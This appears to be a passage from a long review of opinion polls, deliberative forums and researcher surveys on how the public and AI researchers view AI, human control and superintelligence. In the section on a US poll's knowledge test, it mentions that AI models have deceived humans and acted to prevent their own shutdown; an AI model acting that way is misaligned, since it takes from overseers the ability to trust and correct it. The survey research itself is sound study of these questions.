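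To learn what people hoped for, it asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted each person's answer into one main category. Many people started by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families.

The most common hope was to do better work (18.8%), followed by personal growth and wellbeing (13.7%) and help with managing daily life (13.5%). Only 9.4% mainly wanted AI to solve society's problems, and they talked mostly about healthcare and education. None of the nine categories was about who should hold power or whether AI should be part of society.

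The interviewer also asked how AI could develop in ways that went against people's hopes or values, and Claude could put each answer in more than one category. The closest to our subject was "existential risk", at 6.7%, which covered extinction and AI that is superintelligent, uncontrollable or at odds with humanity. Worries about human autonomy, at 21.9%, included both AI making decisions without oversight and people becoming passive. We therefore can't tell exactly how many people brought up a long-run arrangement. It was probably a small minority, and most of them seem to have described a future they feared rather than one they wanted.

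The question's wording partly explains this. It asked what AI would do "for you", so a person with firm views on who should rule in 200 years had little reason to mention them. Each person's hopes were also assigned to a single category, which hides any second hope. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) warns that its measures depend on what people happened to mention, and that Claude's guesses about details such as occupation could be wrong. Everyone interviewed already used Claude and had chosen to talk about AI.

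### The same worries on a list

For its Public Record, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov recruited them from its online panel, set quotas in each state, and weighted the results on state, age, gender, education, and race and ethnicity. The reported margin of error is ±0.6 points, but that doesn't account for the bias of an opt-in panel.

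Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first, chosen by 48%, ahead of helping people with disabilities at 36%. Respondents also rated how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. The table compares these answers with the worries that Claude users raised themselves, though the categories match only roughly.

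| Worry | Raised by Claude users in interviews | Americans worried when shown a list |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss (in the interviews, also wider economic harm) | 22.3% | 64% |
| People losing the ability to think for themselves | 16.3% | 56% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | 52% |
| AI out of control | 6.7% | 25% to 50% |

Anthropic's text gives no exact figure for AI "going rogue". The range in the table follows from its statements that each harm worried at least a quarter of respondents and that only three harms, the first three in the table, worried a majority.

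Each worry was at least roughly three times as common in the survey that offered a list as in the interviews. Some of this gap comes from the different samples, but a list also brings up dangers people wouldn't have thought of. Open answers are a better guide to what is already on people's minds, while a list shows what concerns them once somebody mentions it. So the fact that few people raised losing control of AI in the interviews doesn't show that the rest are indifferent to it.

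Limiting the number of choices also reveals people's priorities, as two survey results on AI policy show. When Anthropic's respondents picked the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm and 27% chose slowing development for safety. Many of the people who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast may want a slower pace but think other measures matter more.

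A pollster could ask about long-run arrangements with an open question, such as "How would you like humans and AI to live together in 200 years, if at all?" This names the subject without suggesting an answer.

### How deliberation works

Most people have little reason to study superintelligence, because their opinion will hardly affect what happens. James Fishkin of Stanford University, who devised the deliberative poll in 1988, calls this "rational ignorance". He told democracy.community that deliberative polls overcome it by giving each person one voice in a group of ten instead of one in millions.

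*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll on chatbots that Stanford ran with Meta. YouGov first surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked if they would like to join an online discussion. About a third (5,476) were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group that would only answer surveys.

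Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people took part. They received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. They then discussed the proposals in small groups by video, on a platform that managed speaking turns and prompted quiet people to speak. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. Afterwards the participants answered the survey again, as did 1,108 people in the control group.

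Citizens' assemblies take longer. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that the larger ones bring together about 100 people for about 20 days. Organisers typically choose members by lottery from among volunteers.

The Meta poll changed some general opinions about AI. The table shows the share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact.

| | Spain | Germany | United States | Brazil |
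|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussions | 65.8% | 56.4% | 49.8% | 77.6% |
| After the discussions | 74.6% | 61.0% | 54.4% | 81.7% |
| Increase in points | 8.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

All four increases were statistically significant, but they don't measure the effect of discussion alone. To estimate that effect, researchers subtract any change in the control group, whose opinions might also have shifted during those weeks. The share of Americans in the forum who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, so some people may have become more positive because they had tried one.

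In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points, so participants didn't simply become less critical.

### What groups have discussed

Organisers have mostly asked groups about AI products and their regulation. The 38 proposals in the Meta poll were about how chatbots should treat users, including whether to seem human or remember past conversations. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the residents approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations.

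One deliberative poll dealt more directly with human control. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for their users. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for medical and financial tasks. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they were more open to letting agents act independently if there were safeguards, such as final approval by the user. Neither summary reports how many people changed their minds.

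In an experiment by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, described in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, people became more supportive of using AI in decision processes after learning about specific uses. The experiment had a control group, so it is fairly good evidence that information can increase acceptance of AI. But it was about particular decisions, and people who accept AI advice on these may still want humans to have final authority over AI in general.

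Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the world's people and be independent of governments and leading AI companies. They think companies and countries would rather slow down together than race, but will race unless they trust their rivals to hold back, which requires a witness whom all sides believe. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched in 2026, also wants citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. An assembly on the pace of development would produce preferences about policies rather than outcomes.

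### Global Dialogues

The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project has come closer to asking about long-run arrangements. Its *Global Dialogues* describes online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes with people recruited through Prolific. The sessions use Remesh, a platform for text discussions among hundreds of people. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains that participants in such a session learn about an issue, discuss it, and then give their views. They can also vote on each other's ideas.

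In its ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. Asked to suppose that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans, 65.8% still said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under. This is probably the best evidence so far that many people want human rule for its own sake, because "never" has no time limit and assuming AI is more accurate removes one practical reason for keeping humans in charge.

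However, an accurate AI isn't necessarily safe or wise. A respondent could accept that AI makes few mistakes and still worry that whoever owns it would abuse its power. It is also unclear what would make a decision about rules accurate, since people disagree about what rules are for.

One widely supported reason for having humans decide was that decisions affect humans but not AI. At least 45% of every demographic group the project measured agreed. Someone who relies on this reason might have to change their mind if AI became conscious, because decisions would then affect it too.

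For community decisions, 49.7% of respondents most wanted AI to help them understand the issues and then to decide for themselves. Only 8.4% most wanted a human to decide for them, and 3.7% most wanted an AI to do so.

The result also casts some doubt on the Rasmussen poll in which 41% of young American voters supported giving an AI control of most policy decisions. The ninth round's sample was also young, with 67% under 35, but about two-thirds answered "never". Part of the gap may be due to the leading way Rasmussen introduced its question, and part to the different mix of countries.

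Earlier rounds also found some support for AI authority. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. It also reports that 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives, but that figure is probably a mix-up. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37% for almost the same question, and 58% for people who trust chatbots more than their representatives. The sixth round, described in the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, found 38%. In that round, about eight in ten wanted AI to ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this made it slower.

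The organisers say that Global Dialogues reveal considered judgments, but an hour of typing allows much less deliberation than a weekend of conversation. The published figures don't include participants' opinions from before the session, so they don't show whether taking part changed anyone's mind. The project says the ninth round isn't a nationally representative poll.

### Does deliberation reveal what people really want?

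When someone answers a pollster without having a preference (a non-attitude), later deliberation may help her form one, and the organisers influence which one she forms. Supporters of deliberation often say that it reveals what people really want, unlike quick answers to a pollster, but in this case she had no hidden preference to reveal.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that sponsors and organisers act as gatekeepers by choosing the experts and priorities, and that assemblies have struggled to redefine the questions put to them. The Meta poll fits this criticism because Meta picked the four countries, and participants discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build more powerful AI. Global Dialogues lets partners, including AI companies, submit questions.

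Defenders can point to the advisory committee, the competing experts and the groups' power to choose what to ask them. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research finding that elite framing doesn't easily manipulate such groups. These safeguards protect well against a one-sided briefing, but they don't help if the agenda leaves out the most important question. They might also be weaker for superintelligence, because experts disagree about basic facts such as whether anyone could control it. Organisers could randomly assign groups to briefings written by either opponents or supporters of superintelligence, and see whether the groups reach the same conclusions.

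Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned. The Meta results partly fit this, because majorities in Brazil, Germany and Spain already saw AI as positive and those majorities grew. But they would also have grown if people had simply learned about AI's benefits. Chang and colleagues report that chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together. People didn't always move towards the more popular answer either. In Germany, for example, agreement that chatbots will make people less lonely rose from 31.3% to 38.9%.

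*From Clicks to Consensus* says that deliberation can overcome polarization and typically produces a lot of agreement. Agreement isn't always a good sign, though, because some members may give in to social pressure. Unlike a show of hands, a private survey at the end gives some protection against this.

The people who take part may also differ from the public. In the Meta poll, a third of those surveyed were interested and 39% of those invited turned up, so about 13% would have taken part if the organisers had invited everyone interested. Among the American participants, 68% had at least some tertiary education. YouGov's weighting can correct for education, but not for an unusual interest in AI.

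Chang and colleagues consider the participants highly representative and compare their attitudes with the control group's. But everyone in the control group had also expressed interest in joining, so the two groups could resemble each other and both differ from the public. Comparing the participants' first answers with those of all 16,344 people surveyed would be a better check.

After a weekend studying AI, participants no longer resemble the public, even if they were a perfectly representative sample at the start. Supporters of group deliberation reply that this is the point, because they want to know what the public would think if everyone had the same chance to learn. On this view, the results are a forecast of informed opinion, and they depend on what the organisers taught. Whether such idealized preferences should guide decisions is a separate question.

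Opinions that don't change may be easier to interpret. The Stanford lab stresses that these are considered judgments too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. If 65% of a group said AI should never make the rules, both before a deliberation and after hearing the best case for AI rule, we could be fairly confident that the briefing hadn't produced that majority.

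## Differences between countries and social groups

Pollsters have compared attitudes to AI in many countries, but they nearly always ask about current AI, including how people feel about AI products and how governments should regulate them. Someone can like a translation app without wanting superintelligence to exist, so these comparisons are only indirect evidence of what people want in the long run.

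### Feelings about present-day AI

The broadest recent comparison is *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI products and services, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Overall, almost as many people felt excited as nervous, and many felt both.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, has more detail on the previous year's Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. In that survey, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. In China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Attitudes within a country can also change quickly. In India, nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points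 in one year, while excitement rose by only 2.

Other polls also find more enthusiasm than American surveys would suggest. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled. But when Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third said AI development was among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026).

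Whom people trust to regulate AI varies greatly by country. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of people in Singapore trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 54% on average and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. Across 25 countries surveyed by Pew, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People who want humans to control superintelligence may therefore disagree sharply about which humans should control it.

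### Regulation in seven countries

The best cross-national evidence on policy preferences comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals that randomly varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

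Safety mattered most. Proposals that put it first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first (about 56% against 44%). The other two features made only about a quarter as much difference. The 12-point gap probably understates the preference for safety. If the researchers drew each proposal's features independently, half the pairs had the same objective and couldn't show a preference between safety and innovation, so the safety proposal must have won about 62% of the time in the other half.

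| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
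| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

The Chinese result on safety was in the same direction as the others but just missed statistical significance (P = 0.072). China was also among the countries with the strongest support for regulating AI, so its people don't seem to want AI left unregulated. Public support for an international ban on superintelligence might be harder to win in China and the United States than elsewhere, since neither public preferred international regulation. But the proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people might see a greater need for cooperation if the danger were extinction.

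An older poll suggests similar agreement on testing. In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned a survey in nine countries. Support for having independent experts test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore.

### Cross-national questions about superintelligence

Very few pollsters have asked about superintelligence in more than one country. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, lists only 12 questions about superintelligence and loss of control, from three organisations and ten countries. Average agreement across these questions was 61.6%, but they measure how concerned people are, not which arrangement they would choose.

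The ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey asked about rule by AI, but it had too few respondents per country to show much about differences between countries. Its 1,103 respondents came from 69 countries, an average of 16 each, and even a random sample of 16 people has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

In Coleman and colleagues' extinction studies, American and Chinese participants were about equally likely to call human extinction bad. Both samples were small, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. Still, the results don't suggest that the Chinese public is more enthusiastic about AI because it cares less about humanity's survival. Nobody appears to have asked representative samples in several countries to choose between human rule, AI rule, a shared society and no superintelligence.

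### Obstacles to comparing countries

Translation could distort a survey that compares countries. The French word *contrôle* often means checking or inspection, so a French respondent might take "human control of AI" to mean that humans inspect it, while an American might take it to mean that humans can shut it down. The survey could avoid this by naming the specific power, for example by asking whether humans should always be able to shut the AI down.

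People in some countries may also be more inclined to agree with any survey statement or to choose the ends of a scale. A tendency to agree can't easily explain the enthusiasm in China and Indonesia, because people who agree with everything would say that AI makes them both excited and nervous. Those two countries had the highest levels of excitement in the 2025 Ipsos survey, but fewer than half of their respondents were nervous. Asking people to choose between two proposals, as in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, also reduces this bias because nobody can agree with both.

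Differences between samples are harder to correct for. Stanford HAI describes an online University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. The Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country's population as a whole. More than 80% of employees in the Nigerian and Indian samples used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Yet data on whole populations show more AI use in richer countries. Both findings can be right if Nigerians who answer online surveys use AI a lot and most other Nigerians don't.

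The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they accounted for age and education, so it is less likely that young graduates alone produced the pattern. Respondents may still differ from other people in their countries in other ways. For example, a farmer with a degree and a good internet connection may be unlike his neighbours.

### Supporters and opponents of superhuman AI in the United States

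Surveys within one country avoid translation problems. Two American polls bear more directly on superintelligence and break down answers by social group, though they mainly measure policy preferences. In its 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette profiled the 64% of adults who wanted superhuman AI never built or delayed until proven safe, and the 16% who wanted development to continue under current conditions.

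Opponents were older (45% were 55 or over) and more often women (55%), and 27% had never used AI tools. Supporters were younger (39% were under 35) and mostly men (66%), and 22% worked in technology and 42% used AI every day. They also leaned Republican (47%) and were more likely than other adults to be Black (24%) or live in big cities (34%).

These figures show the makeup of each group, so the fact that 66% of supporters were men doesn't mean that 66% of men were supporters. If men and women each made up half the sample, about 21% of men and 11% of women were supporters, while 58% of men and 70% of women were opponents. Most supporters (78%) worked outside technology or did not work.

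### Measured knowledge and claimed expertise

Bryson Gillette also tested whether respondents knew which of 16 things AI can already do. People who scored higher were more worried about superhuman AI.

| Score out of 16 | Share of adults | Extinction is a good reason not to build it | Abundance is a good reason to build it | Never build it, or wait for proof | Continue under current conditions | Expect it to be built |
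|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16) | 24% | 79% | 71% | 72% | 13% | 77% |
| Moderate (8–11) | 61% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 15% | 66% |
| Low (0–7) | 15% | 48% | 54% | 49% | 23% | 54% |

The last column is a forecast. High scorers were the most likely both to expect superhuman AI and to oppose building it under current conditions, which may be why they took its risks more seriously.

High scorers were also more likely to accept reasons in favour of superhuman AI, so part of the gap on risks may come from a greater willingness to give definite answers. On average, they called a reason good about 8 points more often than low scorers did for the six benefits in the survey, and about 25 points more often for the six risks. That willingness could explain the gap on benefits, but probably not most of the gap on risks.

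Unrestricted development was supported by 46% of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert and 52% of those who said they worked in AI or machine learning. Support was 39% among both technology workers and daily AI users, the same as among people with low scores.

Both patterns can hold because the test and the self-rating measure different things. A retired teacher who follows the news might know that AI models have resisted shutdown but call her knowledge "basic", while a young man who uses chatbots all day might call himself an expert and get half the test wrong. Such people seem to be common in the poll, where 80% of high scorers described their knowledge as only basic or working, rather than advanced or expert.

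The test also partly measures awareness of danger. Two of its items gave respondents points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent a shutdown, which are both good reasons to worry about control. The result would be more informative if the firm left those items out and checked whether high scorers were still more worried. It would also help to tell a random group about these abilities and see whether their views changed.

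Self-rated experts may be more favourable because they like using AI, or because their income depends on it. Some may also have answered carelessly. Careless respondents would do badly on the test, claim rare expertise and support whatever they were asked about, which would make low scorers and "experts" look alike. About half of the AI workers supported unrestricted development, even though their most popular approach was heavily regulated development, which may be a sign of careless answers. The poll can't separate these explanations. People who say in a general survey that they work in AI are also not a proper sample of AI researchers.

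### Age, sex and party

The AI Policy Institute says age was the widest demographic split in its June 2026 poll of likely voters. Among voters under 35, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The table's figures come from the institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks down every answer by group.

| Group | People | More concerned than excited | Want an off switch | Want proof of control before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI | Support a bill requiring safety tests |
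|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 215 | 41% | 74% | 76% | 46% |
| 35–49 | 282 | 50% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| 50–64 | 204 | 53% | 87% | 83% | 76% |
| 65 and over | 306 | 73% | 94% | 91% | 83% |
| Men | 474 | 47% | 87% | 83% | 73% |
| Women | 533 | 65% | 85% | 82% | 70% |
| Democrats | 362 | 61% | 88% | 84% | 72% |
| Republicans | 339 | 52% | 83% | 83% | 72% |
| Independents | 305 | 55% | 86% | 79% | 69% |

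The age gap was even wider, at 37 points, on the bill requiring safety tests. But given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, 64% of young voters chose the ban, about the same as voters overall.

Careless answers are more common in some opt-in samples than others, but random clicking alone can't explain the age gap. If a third of under-35s had clicked at random and the rest had agreed with the oldest voters, support for an off switch would fall from 94% to about 74%, as observed. But concern would fall only from 73% to about 60%, not to the observed 41%, and support for the bill would fall only to about 66%, not 46%.

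Even so, the age gap in concern may be much smaller than this poll suggests. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in the same month, using a probability sample. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the share who were more concerned at each age:

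| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that, for the first time, a majority of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults on this question shrank from 20 points to 4 in two years.

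The AI Policy Institute found less concern than Pew among younger people and more among older people. The two polls used different wording, but a question that merely sounded more alarming should have raised concern at every age. The difference more likely comes from whom they surveyed. The AI Policy Institute polled likely voters from web panels, while Pew polled a random sample of all adults, so Pew's figures are probably the better guide to the country as a whole.

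Women were 18 percentage points more likely than men to be concerned about AI, but women and men gave almost the same answers about human control. An off switch may appeal equally to people who fear AI and to people who are excited about it and want it to be safe.

Party differences on control were also small. The 5-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on the off switch is within the margin of error for that difference, which is about 7 points after allowing for weighting. The parties differed more on regulation. The institute's own crosstabs show that 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a temporary ban to no regulation. That 17-point gap is well beyond chance, and it contradicts the institute's claims that partisan differences are "negligible" and that the widest is 11 points, on export controls. The parties agree that humans should be able to control AI but disagree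 about how far governments should go to restrict it.

Differences between ethnic groups are less certain. The sample included only 55 Hispanic voters, so their results have a margin of error of about 18 points.

### Income, education, values and trust

Income seems to divide people more than party does. A Quinnipiac University poll (April 2025) found that 60% of Americans in households earning over $200,000 a year thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59% of those in households earning under $50,000 thought it would do more harm. Richer people may have more to gain from AI, for example because they own shares or have jobs that AI makes easier, but the poll didn't test this.

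The effect of education is less clear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed, but in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The students were also young and answered a year later, so the difference does not show that education makes people complacent. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 80% of graduates supported the bill on safety tests, compared with 66% of other voters.

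Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for AI regulation and trust in government or technology companies, or between support and left-right ideology. Trust may matter more for views on who should hold power, since someone who trusts nobody could want AI regulated but object to every available regulator. In the Bryson Gillette poll, one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, rising to 35% among those who had never used AI.

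Personality may also affect people's views of AI. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of 402 Americans recruited through Prolific. More agreeable and socially confident people tended to be more positive about AI's large-scale effects, and lonely and neurotic people more negative. The study is small and old, and its overall finding of optimism may no longer hold.

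Some objections to AI may be about moral limits rather than practical harm. In June 2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 59.4% of Americans thought AI crosses boundaries that should not be crossed. Religion could be one source of these objections, but neither of the two main American polls breaks down its answers by religion. This is a serious gap for research on long-run arrangements, because someone who believes that only humans have souls has a reason to reject AI successors however happy or wise they seem, and better safety tests wouldn't change her mind.

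### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Several explanations of these differences have statistical support, most of it correlational. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally more strongly preferred safety over innovation. This doesn't explain why some people see more risk than others.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between gender and support for regulation, although in American polls women report more worry about AI than men do. This may be because Lundgren and Tallberg compared men and women who saw similar levels of risk. If women support regulation mainly because they see more risk, such a comparison would hide the difference.

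Economic hopes are a common explanation for differences between countries. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers the 2025 survey, says that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks". But people might instead expect AI to help the economy because they already like it. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put less weight on safety because they want growth, and that people in China and the United States are less keen on international rules because their countries lead in AI. These are reasonable guesses, but with only seven countries, many other explanations would fit equally well.

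Fear for jobs may explain why young Americans have become more worried about AI. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Their concern about AI rose over the same period, but that doesn't show that fear for jobs caused the rise. Fear for jobs also can't fully explain why the age gap shrank, because concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 9 points in those two years.

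Of the possible explanations, differences in the information people receive have the best experimental support. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, warnings of catastrophe made readers more negative about AI's effect on society, so groups that hear such warnings more often might become more worried. But nobody has shown that differences in what people read explain the gaps between countries, age groups, or high and low scorers. To test this, researchers could give the same balanced briefing to random samples in several countries and see whether the gaps narrow.

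## Where AI researchers and the public disagree

Reports about what "AI experts" think often group together three kinds of people. Academic AI researchers publish papers about the technology, and most work at universities. The staff of leading AI companies include researchers, but also lawyers and salespeople. Specialists in AI risk or forecasting study what AI may do to society, and some have never built an AI system.

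The groups overlap, but their views can differ widely. In the 2019 extinction study, people who considered existential risk the most important cause were far more likely than other participants to find extinction uniquely bad. A researcher who works on software that reads medical scans may never have thought about whether it is.

Most surveys of AI researchers and the public ask for forecasts, or ask whether AI's effects will be good or bad. Some also measure policy preferences, but very few ask about long-run arrangements.

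### AI that has experiences

The most direct comparison comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, Noemi Dreksler and her colleagues asked 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults the same questions. They told respondents that an AI with subjective experience would perceive and feel things from its own point of view, for example by seeing, hearing, or feeling pleasure or pain.

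The two groups made similar forecasts. The table shows the median answers.

| Chance that AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never exist | 10% | 25% |

Only the difference on "never" was clearly more than chance. In another version of the question, about the year by which such AI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer in both groups was 2050.

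They disagreed much more about what anyone should do. Most of these statements measure policy preferences, and the last measures a belief about risk.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% agreed | 85% agreed |
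| Governments should ban it | 66% disagreed | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed | 66% agreed |
| It is more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% agreed, 25% disagreed | 59% agreed, 14% disagreed |

Each person rated a random half of the statements, so about 290 researchers and 410 members of the public answered each one. The 24-point gap between the two groups on never building such AI is far too large to be due to chance.

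The two groups' forecasts were too close to explain that gap. The public saw more danger, which probably explains part of it. But most of the public also thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, while no such task got a majority among researchers. That belief should have made the public less willing to say nobody should build AI with subjective experience, since they would be giving up more, yet they were more willing. So some of the gap probably comes from different values, such as how much risk is acceptable for the sake of progress.

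The result on bans conflicts with the AIMS survey, in which 66% of Americans with an opinion supported a ban on sentient AI in late 2024. In this survey, only 43% of the public supported a government ban, excluding people who neither agreed nor disagreed. The public's split on bans (43% to 57%) is the exact reverse of its split on developers. This may be a coincidence, but even if someone swapped the ban figures by mistake, support would be 57%, still below the AIMS figure.

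Researchers and the public mostly agreed about rights for AI. Strong majorities of both thought an AI with subjective experience should have responsibilities, such as answering for its actions, and more people agreed than disagreed that it deserved respect and legal protection. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, and "computing rights" such as access to energy and self-development, though more of the public than of researchers supported computing rights (49% against 35%).

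These answers come closer to preferences about outcomes than anything else in the surveys of researchers. They suggest support for a society in which conscious AI has duties and some protection but little power, and they give no sign that researchers are more eager than the public to share political power with it. But the data is two and a half years old, and no newer survey appears to have asked both groups the same questions.

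### Benefits and harms

Researchers are much more positive than the public about AI in general. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 people who had recently posted papers in AI and related fields. Of these, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks outweigh the benefits (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). In a 2023 government survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

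The 87% combines people who think AI does more good than harm with people who think it does as much harm as good, so it doesn't measure enthusiasm. The researchers also came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the British public. The UCL team found that researchers based in Britain didn't hold markedly different views on the major issues.

Fewer than 1% of the researchers said they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. But the two groups chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

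Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in the United States in 2024, as Stanford HAI reports. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, whom it defined as US residents whose work related to AI and who had written for or presented at AI conferences.

| Area | Experts expecting a positive effect over 20 years | US adults expecting one |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
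| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

These questions mix a forecast with a value judgment. An expert and a shop assistant could both expect AI to replace most cashiers but disagree about whether that would be good. Pew's question about the number of jobs is closer to a pure forecast, and the gap there was smaller, with 39% of experts and 64% of the public expecting fewer jobs.

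AI scientists who see large benefits in AI often see large risks too. O’Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard that grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their views of both. The largest group, 40.9%, perceived high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. The public was more likely to be sceptical or to have no clear view.

### A 5% chance of extinction and a 3% share of worries

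In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to assign probabilities, adding up to 100%, to possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median researcher gave a 5% probability to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 57.8% of researchers gave at least 5%. Yet 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

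O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the written answers mentioned existential risk. The team sees this as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term, speculative risks.

Both results can be right, because the first survey measured forecasts and the second measured which worry comes first to mind. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 95% chance that it will flood the internet with disinformation, and name disinformation as her main worry.

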